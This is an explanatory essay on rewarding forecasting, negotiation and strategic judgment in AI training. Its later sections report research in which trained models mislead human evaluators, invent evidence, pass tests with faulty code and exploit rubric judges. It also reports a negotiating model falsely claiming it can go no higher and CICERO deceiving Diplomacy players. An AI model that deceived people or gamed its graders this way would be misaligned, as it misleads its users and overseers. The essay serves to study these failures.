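Anthropic has since also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. He says no safety incident caused the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

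Pauses of this length delay progress only slightly, so their value depends mostly on what the companies repair during them. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, stopping all progress for 11 days would leave them about 7% shorter than they would have been without the pause, and stopping for six weeks about 23% shorter.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common limit to their models' abilities until they can monitor them better. One measure he suggested is how well a model predicts the next token. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing this measure. A limit based on next-token prediction alone would miss much of what models gain from practising long tasks, and Pachocki proposes combining several measures.

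## How can forecasting be trained when answers arrive late?

A developer can score a ten-hour software task the same day, but can't score a forecast about an election four months away until the election is over. Forecasting does well on objective truth, the first of Wei's five properties, because everyone can agree on who won once the votes are in, but it does badly on speed. If each of R1-Zero's roughly 650 rounds of training had waited four months for answers, the run would have taken more than 200 years.

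The answers are noisy too. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance on a day that stays dry may still have judged the chance correctly.

### Scoring a probability

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

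Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so anyone who averages more than 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% every time.

If the true chance is q, a forecaster who says p can expect to score

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first part is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating worsens the expected score. A reward based on the Brier score therefore favours honest probabilities.

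The difficulty is that luck is usually much the larger part. Suppose the true chance is 70% on every one of a set of unrelated questions. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%, so their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.22. The better forecaster gains 0.07 on the other when an event happens and loses 0.13 when it doesn't, which gives the difference a standard deviation of about 0.092. For the expected lead of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, they need

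$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.092}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 340$$

questions. Even then, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of clearing the threshold.

### Questions that have already resolved

Developers can avoid waiting for answers by training on questions that have already resolved. A language model has seen nothing written after its training data ends, so it may not know the result of an election held last spring. The developer picks a date before the election, shows the model only news from before that date, and scores its forecast immediately, since the result is already known.

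The supply of these questions is limited. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used each question only once, because on a second pass the model learned what had happened. Questions also become outdated when newer models' pretraining data includes the answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, eased the shortage by using language models to turn news articles into questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They started with about 248,000 articles and kept about 52,000 questions.

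Chandak and colleagues filtered so heavily partly because, at one stage, more than 40% of the questions contained their own answers. When they trained on unfiltered questions, the model became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question instead of weighing evidence.

Other leaks are harder to spot. News sites update old articles, so a search for last March's news can return a page rewritten in June. The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose a set of questions that had resolved by 2026 includes one about whether a minister will resign before 2030. She must have resigned, because the question could not resolve to "no" until 2030. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested their model only on questions whose original closing date had passed.

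Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search the web during training, so they had to filter everything it found. They blocked betting sites, removed results dated after the cutoff and had a judge model inspect the rest. In one of their examples, the trained model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The filter rejected pages the model tried to read, and in its notes the model still treated the 2024 election as undecided. It put the chance at 20%, the answer was no, and it received a good score of 0.04. A model that reached 20% through excellent research would have received the same score.

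### Learning from lucky outcomes

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much luck slows learning. He trained a small model in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first method rewarded the model for how close it came to the real answer. The second did the same but randomly replaced each answer with 100 or 0, so an answer of 60 had a 60% chance of becoming 100. The third rewarded only correct formatting. After 512 examples, the model got about 75% of the original answers right with the first method, 65% on average with the second and 67.5% with the third. Training on the randomized answers was usually worse than training with no information about the answers.

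Levy had the same trouble with real events. Models he trained on outcomes ended up giving every question a 50% chance. He got better results by using prices from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, because the price of a bet roughly reflects the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. But a model rewarded for matching the crowd gets no credit for being right when the crowd is wrong.

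In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that his results on outcomes were probably weaker because he used ordinary GRPO, which encourages overconfidence by dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a model's forecasts cluster around 90% for events that have a 90% chance of happening. Without that division, training pushes the model slightly upwards when an event happens, towards the attempts that gave higher probabilities, and nine times as strongly downwards when it doesn't. Because the events happen nine times as often as they don't, the pushes balance and the model stays at 90%. The division makes every push the same size, so the more frequent upward pushes move the model towards certainty.

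*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result for questions with several possible answers. The effect can be large. Turtel and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary GRPO put 39.3% of forecasts at 0–10% or 90–100%, compared with 7.9% without the division.

### Five experiments

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports the other main experiment. All five experiments used resolved questions, but they can't be ranked by score because each used a different test.

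| Experiment | Training questions | Reward | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 10,000 from Polymarket and about 100,000 generated | Brier score | 14 billion parameters | 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.190, against 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 from news, plus 2,000 from Metaculus | Accuracy plus Brier score | 8 billion | 302 open-ended news questions | Better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter model |
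| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 5,120 from news | Log score | 32 billion | 293 Metaculus questions | Improved from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | Brier score | 35 billion | 265 Polymarket questions | 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.189 for the market |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 Polymarket events, at 3,965 event-dates | Brier score | 106 billion | 230 Polymarket events | Improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on a different scale |

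The scores in the last result are higher because they sum the squared errors for every possible answer. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771.

Some of the margins are tiny. The model that Afifi and colleagues present as ahead of Opus 4.5 leads by only 0.002, and both models did slightly worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Over 265 questions, luck would typically shift the difference by about 0.006, even if the two models' forecasts differed no more than in the 70% and 60% example. The test was hard because the models couldn't see market prices and it excluded questions that those prices showed as nearly settled, but the market's forecasts were far better on the same questions.

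The 2025 model's lead of 0.012 over o1 is statistically significant by the usual test, although it came from combining seven forecasts per question. The market's lead over that model was more than three times as large. Still, the model's forecasts seemed to contain information that market prices did not. In a simulation, betting on them returned about 10%, with nearly all the profit coming from questions that the market priced close to even.

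*Future-as-Label* reports a much bigger improvement. Its reward, the log score, penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that happens loses 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for one who says 50%. Before training, the model did barely better than it would have by always answering 50%. Training halved its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often events happen. Much of the gain probably came from learning not to be overconfident.

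Ye and colleagues tested how much training had improved the model's research and how much it had improved the model's ability to turn evidence into probabilities. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. When the same model read articles found by each of the two, the trained model's selection improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. So training mostly improved how the model turned evidence into probabilities.

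Asking about each event on several dates instead of one also improved the score, from 0.668 to 0.626. But every forecast about an event shares the same outcome, so extra dates can't average out the luck in that outcome.

Open-ended questions need a different reward. Chandak and colleagues first used only a version of the Brier score that gave nothing for a forecast with zero confidence, and the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scored only about 0.01 on average, so the reward barely favored guessing over answering "Unknown". Adding a full point for a correct answer raised that average to 0.11 and cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The trained model also became better calibrated on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, a modest example of transfer.

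### AI wins the Metaculus Cup

General-purpose models with good research tools have meanwhile caught up with very good human forecasters. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In a tournament from January to April, Metaculus compared a team of the best AI forecasters with ten professionals on 99 questions. The AI team finished 1.25 points behind, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The 95% interval ran from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead, so 99 questions weren't enough to show which team was better. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

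The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to humans and AI systems. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September, an AI won the Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data.

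One Cup is limited evidence because it has only about fifty questions. In the earlier example, the forecaster who always says 60% would beat the one who correctly says 70% in about 22% of fifty-question contests. The human entrants also weren't necessarily the best in the world. But the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Its author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

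These successes aren't clear evidence for training on outcomes. Hindustan Times attributes much of the improvement to companies making their general language models larger. The start-ups also rerun their systems on resolved questions to see which instructions and sources would have improved the forecasts. This can improve an AI forecaster without further training its underlying model.

### Decades ahead and without precedent

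A model can practise only on events that happened between the end of its training data and today, usually a period of months or a couple of years. To train a model on ten-year forecasts, a developer would need one that had read nothing from the last ten years, which would probably make it much weaker. The questions in *Future-as-Label* resolved within days or weeks, and the Cup covers four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

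Developers can check distant forecasts for consistency before the outcomes are known, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong. If a model gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2027 but a 20% chance of happening by 2028, at least one forecast must be wrong. Chandak and colleagues found that training on short-range questions made forecasts up to 2028 more consistent.

Forecasts of unprecedented events are hard to score even when the deadline is close, because there are too few similar cases to show which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many possible disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each 0.1%. If 1% is right, separating the two forecasters by two standard errors would take about 2,000 unrelated questions with the Brier score, or about 1,100 with the log score.

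Policy questions are also hard to train on because a policy that nobody tries never produces an outcome to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. They have probably improved since then.

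Forecasting over weeks or months has a good training reward, because old news can supply thousands of objective answers and using more questions reduces the noise. It is therefore an exception to premise 3. A diplomat who wants to know whether a rival will break an agreement this year can already get a useful forecast in about ten minutes for a few dollars. Forecasts for longer decisions, such as whether a government should sign a thirty-year treaty, rely on skill at short-range questions transferring to much longer ones, and nobody has yet been able to measure whether it does.

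## What could reward negotiation and strategic judgment?

Unlike a forecaster, a negotiator can't get much practice from old records. A transcript shows how a supplier answered an offer of £40, but not how she would have answered £35. Researchers therefore train models in simulated negotiations, where another model plays the supplier and a program calculates what each side gained.

### What to reward in a bargain

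Suppose A and B have to settle two issues, the delivery date and the warranty length. Winning on the delivery date is worth 8 points to A and 3 to B, and winning on the warranty is worth 2 to A and 7 to B. If they split an issue, each gets half the points they would get for winning it.

| Deal | A's payoff | B's payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins both issues | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Each wins the issue it values more | 8 | 7 | 56 |
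| They split both issues | 5 | 5 | 25 |

If A's reward is its own payoff, A does best by taking both issues. In a GRPO group with one attempt ending in each deal, taking both issues would get an advantage of +1.14, the trade +0.16 and the split −1.30. If the reward is instead the product of the two sides' payoffs, the trade would get +1.27, the split −0.09 and taking both issues −1.18.

The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising this product in 1950, measuring each side's payoff as its gain over having no deal. The trade also has the higher sum of payoffs, 15 points to 10, but that ranking depends on the units each side uses. If A's points were multiplied by ten, the sum would be 100 if A took everything and only 87 for the trade, but the trade would still have the higher product.

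A selfish reward can teach A to make concessions, because B can refuse a deal. If B rejects anything below 5 points, A does best by keeping the whole first issue and giving B five-sevenths of the second. A then gets about 8.6 points and B gets 5, so A makes most of the available trade while pursuing only its own score. What a selfish reward teaches therefore depends on how firm the practice opponent is.

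The product has a different weakness, because calculating it requires knowing both sides' true payoffs. A developer can assign them in a simulation, but real negotiators have reasons to lie about theirs. If B claimed to value the issues at 6 and 4, the deal with the highest product would also give B a sixth of the first issue. B would gain half a point from the lie and A would lose about 1.3.

### CICERO

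In the board game Diplomacy, seven players form and break alliances while fighting over a map of Europe. Talking is central to the game, but a program can easily tell who won. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes how Meta's CICERO reached human level in 2022 by combining a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with planning algorithms. CICERO also needed extensive training on human games.

CICERO's victories are weak evidence of negotiating skill. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between CICERO and people, with over 200 hours of human play. CICERO consistently outplayed the people through strategy, but it was poor at deception and persuasion.

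CICERO still deceived people. According to *AI Deception* (2023), Meta tried to make it honest, but when playing as France it plotted with Germany to trick England. The two findings are compatible, because a player can lie without being good at it. They also show that a score for winning may not reflect how a player won or treated its allies.

### Training language models to bargain

More recent experiments apply reinforcement learning directly to the conversation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to haggle over products listed on Amazon. When a deal was possible, the reward was the share of the available savings that the buyer captured:

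$$R = \frac{\text{budget} - \text{agreed price}}{\text{budget} - \text{seller's cost}}$$

A buyer with a budget of $50 who pays $35 for something that cost the seller $30 would score 0.75. Buyers scored 0 if they failed to reach a deal and −1 if they offered more than their budget.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and sellers began to refuse. It then raised its offers a little, and deals recovered. Later it lowered its opening offers again but kept closing about 90% of possible deals. In one test it had a budget of $56, opened at $10 and paid $30 after falsely telling the seller "I can go no higher." The reward did not penalize this false claim.

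On products held back for testing, training raised the buyer's average reward from 0.013 to 0.766. Against GPT-5.4, a tougher seller that wasn't used in training, the trained buyer scored 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as a buyer against the same seller. But the trained buyer closed 75% of its deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91.4%. When price is the only issue, a deal divides a fixed gain between the two sides, and without a deal that gain is lost. So the trained buyer got more for itself than GPT-5.4 did, but the buyer and seller together got less.

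When a negotiation covers several issues, a selfish negotiator can also gain by finding trades among them. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) used GRPO to train language models of four sizes as sellers on contracts with 7 to 10 terms, rewarding each seller for its own payoff. They then tested the sellers in 1,152 negotiations with two language models not used in training.

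In the first set-up, the two largest sellers improved mostly at their buyers' expense. The buyers lost 88% and 93% as much as the sellers gained, and the total payoff didn't detectably change. When the researchers tripled the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, the buyers' losses fell to 55% and 48% of the sellers' gains, and the total payoff rose. So with the same selfish reward, the sellers gained mostly by taking from buyers in one run, and about equally by taking from buyers and by increasing the total payoff in the other. Each version had only one training run, so luck may explain some of the difference.

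One of their smaller sellers, trained at ten times the original rate, improved mainly against the buyer from the same model family as its practice opponents. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that a reward calculated by a program "is still a proxy", because the seller can learn the habits of particular opponents instead of learning to negotiate.

Rewarding agreement itself is simpler, but it would also reward every deal in the table above, including the one that leaves B with nothing. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), failed negotiations earned no reward, and the agreement rate rose from about 92% to 97%. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found that imitating good examples roughly doubled their models' share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but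 lost some of the gains. They attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

### When both sides are learning

Selfish training is riskier when both negotiators receive it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which two players simultaneously request shares of some items. If their requests exceed the supply, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

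Under this rule, if A and B each ask only for the issue they value more, A gets 8 and B gets 7. If A asks for everything while B still asks for one issue, A gets 9 and B gets 3.5. If both ask for everything, they get 5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by asking for everything, whatever the other does, but when both do so they end up worse off than if each had asked for one issue.

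Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several language models play greedily in this game and two others, although they had started out fairly cooperative. A joint reward would remove the incentive for greed during training, but a greedy opponent can easily exploit a negotiator that always cooperates. They therefore changed the algorithm to favour actions that help the other player when recent play has gone well, and to do the opposite when it has gone badly. Models that learned this reciprocity earned more together and still resisted exploitation.

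A client usually wants the best deal for itself, so a company that sells negotiating agents has reason to reward them only for the client's payoff. Reciprocity may still serve the client well if the two sides expect to meet again, but in a one-off sale the company has less reason to care what happens to the other side.

### Do the gains hold against people?

Most of these results come from bargaining with other language models, but *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested trained models with human players. GPT-3.5 played against copies of itself, dividing books, hats and balls that each player valued differently. After every 500 games, the researchers trained it to imitate the games that scored above average. They then collected 1,175 games between the models and paid participants.

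| Reward in training | Score against a copy | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.4 to 5.8 | 0.8 to 4.9 |
| Both players' payoffs added together | 0.7 to 12.1 | 4.6 to 11.6 |

Most of the gain carried over to games with people, but much of it came from learning to play the game at all. When the reward was the model's own payoff, training raised the share of its games with people that ended in a valid agreement from 13.3% to 76.5%. Liao and colleagues saw little sign that it had learned negotiating tactics. When they instead rewarded each player for its lead over the other, the model improved against copies of itself but not against GPT-4.

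General-purpose models already bargain well without this training. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with business students at the end of a negotiation course. When only price was at stake, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the available gain over 68 sessions. In 40 sessions on a job offer with several issues, it took 46.2%, which wasn't significantly different from an even split.

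GPT-5 was also good at finding trades. In another job-offer exercise, pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the largest possible joint gain, while two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%. Two copies may understand each other more easily than two strangers do, but the result still suggests that general training transfers to the cooperative part of bargaining. However, when models negotiated with one another, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share.

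People may also treat an AI negotiator differently from a person. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labeled "human" offered about 3.3 points to others labeled "human" but only 2.4 to those labeled "AI agent". A simulated opponent without this bias would give a misleading picture of how people will respond to an AI's offer.

### Rewarding a mediator

A mediator has no side of its own, so a developer can reward it for what the whole group gets. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the best-known example, the Habermas Machine. Members of a group write down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafts a statement that they might all endorse. The members then criticise the draft, and the system revises it.

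*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the system as a language model that writes candidate statements and a reward model that predicts how strongly people will endorse them. Tessler and colleagues trained both over successive rounds of human ratings to maximise the group's approval. This is much like training a reward model to predict changes of opinion, except that the ratings come from everyone in the discussion.

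The experiments had 5,734 participants in total, and about 56% preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators. Groups were also less divided after AI mediation, but not after only reading one another's opinions.

How the developer combines the ratings matters as much as how it combines payoffs in a bargain. Suppose four members of a group of five give a statement 7 out of 10 and the fifth gives it 1, while all five give a second statement 5.5. The first has the higher average, 5.8 against 5.5, even though one person strongly rejects it. If the developer multiplies the ratings instead, the second scores about twice as high. The Habermas Machine took account of dissenting views, but critics object to any use of consensus as a target, because a good discussion can end in disagreement.

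*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a mediator could also write a different kind of statement, one that sets out where a group agrees and where it doesn't, as preparation for a vote or a negotiation. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying takes people so much time. A reward would then also have to measure how faithfully each representative expressed its person's views, since compliant representatives could agree on almost anything.

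Disputes with specific terms are easier to score. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, asked people to play a seller arguing with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Each seller first divided 100 points among the refund, the two sides' bad reviews and the apologies. GPT-5 mediated with written instructions but no special training. It reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did and suggested more trades, but there was only marginal evidence that it increased the joint payoff.

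This set-up could provide a training reward fairly cheaply. Each seller earned $3.50 plus a bonus of up to $3, so 10,000 disputes would cost at most $65,000 in payments. However, when sellers stated their priorities again afterwards, the average rank correlation with their first answers was only 0.58. Even though a program can add up the points exactly, a mediator rewarded for satisfying the first priorities might arrange a deal that the seller no longer wants.

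### Why strategic judgment is harder to reward

Strategic judgment is the ability to choose well when a decision has far-reaching effects and others will respond to it, as when a government decides whether to sign an arms treaty. GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, but the government can make this choice only once. With a single attempt, the advantage is always zero because the group's average reward is that attempt's own reward.

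We would like to reward the difference between what happened after the parties signed an agreement and what would have happened without it, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Forecasting mostly avoids this problem because predicting an election rarely changes who wins.

Comparing different treaties doesn't solve the problem either. Governments are more likely to sign with rivals they already trust a little, so signed treaties might be followed by fewer wars even if signing had no effect. To learn what signing does, a researcher would need similar cases where something close to chance decided whether the governments signed.

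Luck would still hide most of the difference. Suppose a good adviser's decisions lead to ten years of peace 80% of the time and a mediocre adviser's do so 70% of the time. For the expected difference to equal two standard errors, each adviser would need

$$n = \frac{4 \times (0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{0.1^2} = 148$$

unrelated decisions. A government that faced one such decision a year would need almost a century and a half to judge a single adviser, plus ten years to see how the last decision turned out.

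### War games, historical cases and expert ratings

A war game lets players see how each choice might turn out. They can sign a treaty in one game, then start the next from the same position and refuse it. With language models in the other roles, a developer could run thousands of games a day. But somebody has to decide how the simulated rival responds, and the model being trained learns to do well under those assumptions.

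Suppose a threat gains 10 points if the rival backs down and loses 10 if it doesn't, while a compromise scores zero. If the designer assumes that the rival backs down 60% of the time, a threat gains 2 points on average, and the model learns to threaten. If the true figure is 30%, a threat loses 4 points on average. Training on more games with the same assumption would only reinforce the mistake. Human players would be less predictable than a fixed rule, but they wouldn't face real stakes, such as the loss of a city.

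Historical cases involve real rivals and real stakes, and their results are known, but those results are also in the model's training data. If a developer asked what President Kennedy should have done about the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and rewarded the answer "a naval blockade", the model could score well by repeating the historical record. Changing the names might not disguise such a famous crisis. The peaceful ending also doesn't show that a blockade was the best choice, because a different choice might have worked as well with less danger, or Kennedy might have been lucky.

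History is more useful for checking parts of a judgment. Archives sometimes show what a rival intended or how many weapons it had, and a developer could score a model's estimates against those facts if they weren't already in its training data. This would reward understanding the situation, which strategists need, but it wouldn't test whether the model can choose the right action.

Experts can compare actions without waiting for the results. They can read two plans for the same crisis in an afternoon, and they can reward sound reasoning even if bad luck would have ruined the plan. But their ratings measure how good a plan looks to them, and a model may learn to exploit this by producing plans that look better than they are. Experts in strategy also get few clear results to test their own judgment against.

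Diplomacy offers a small example of what such ratings might miss. Before CICERO, Meta built Diplodocus for a version of the game in which players can't talk. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it repeatedly used strategies that experienced players would usually avoid, such as abandoning areas they considered vital to push into places that were easier to defend. An expert player later hesitantly adopted some of its ideas. Experienced players rating each move during training would probably have marked these moves down. The game's final score could show that the moves worked, but a foreign ministry has no comparable score for correcting its experts' judgments.

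## What goes wrong when judgment is trained on weak proxies?

Experts' ratings of a treaty are only a proxy for how well it will work. Goodhart's law describes what usually goes wrong when a proxy is rewarded. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Training on a weak grader can go wrong in two ways. Some answers score well because the grader happened to make a mistake in their favour, so picking the highest scores partly picks lucky errors and wastes some of the training effort. A model can also learn what makes the grader go wrong and do it every time, which can leave the model worse than it was before training.

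### Lucky errors

Suppose a grader scores 100 answers to the same question. The answers' true quality follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the grader adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5.

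Gao and colleagues give a formula for how good that answer really is. When both averages are zero, it simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

The two variances are equal here, so the fraction is one half. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.8, and the rest of its score is luck. A perfect grader would have picked an answer with a true quality of about 2.5.

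Choosing from more answers still helps. The best of 10,000 would score about 5.4 and have a true quality of about 2.7. With errors like these, quality always rises with the score, only more slowly, so ordinary noise can't explain how training makes answers worse. (Errors that are occasionally enormous are an exception, because the top scores may then be almost pure luck.)

### Learned errors

Suppose graders prefer longer policy memos, which has been sensible so far because longer memos covered more. Each page adds one point to the score. The first five pages also add one point each to the memo's true quality, but every later page subtracts half a point because readers lose the thread. A five-page memo then has a score of 5 and a true quality of 5, while a fifteen-page memo has a score of 15 and a true quality of 0. Additional graders with the same preference would still score the longer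 memo higher.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect by letting a large reward model play the part of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. This let them track both the proxy score and the "true" score. The true score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the true score well:

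$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of D_KL and measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before optimization. α sets the early gain, and β sets how much the proxy's errors lower the true score. The first formula applies when a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and the second to reinforcement learning.

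If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score in the first formula would peak at d = 2.5 and return to its starting level at d = 5. Picking the best of about 1,400 answers would reach the peak, but you would have to pick from about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. Picking among finished answers is therefore fairly gentle optimization. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each step starts from the model the previous step produced.

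Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. But the "true" judge in their study was itself a model, so the curves leave out the mistakes people make when judging. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

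In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much extra human feedback would help. They treated a 70-billion-parameter model's judgments as correct and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The largest gain they could reach, as scored by the 70-billion-parameter model, grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%.

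The reason is similar to the one in the 100-answer example. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the feedback can't lead a model to anything better than the best of those answers, which improves slowly as more are drawn at random. The exact law is less certain, because for their smallest reward model, a curve that rises with the logarithm itself fits almost as well and would roughly double the gain. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model on the reward.

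### Fooling human evaluators

A trick that fools a reward model may not fool a person. To test this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). Readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

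| Task | Reward in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Model of people's judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. They became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they hadn't become lazier.

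In the main attempt to replicate this, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll showed that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained could therefore learn to give convincing answers but had almost no way to learn to give correct ones.

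Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't use human evaluators. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that cutting text is common outside the best-funded companies, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check.

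The critics seem right that the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, though it may be better evidence about strategic advice. They could fix the experiment by giving the reward model a passage containing the answer, but no such passage exists for a question like whether a rival will still honour a treaty in thirty years. A grader of answers to such questions is therefore in much the same position as the faulty reward model, and can reward only how convincing the argument is.

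### Exploiting rubrics and judge models

Developers often try to make grading more exact by giving a judge model a rubric, or list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on open-ended medical and science questions. One judge model set the reward, and a panel of three stronger models checked its decisions.

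With a weak judge, the model increasingly learned to get credit for criteria its answers didn't meet. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes. They credited two-part criteria when the answer met only one part, claims that the answer only implied, or content that was only roughly on topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes.

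Training with a strong judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. When the panel of three judges compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' scores by 1.07 points for completeness but lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

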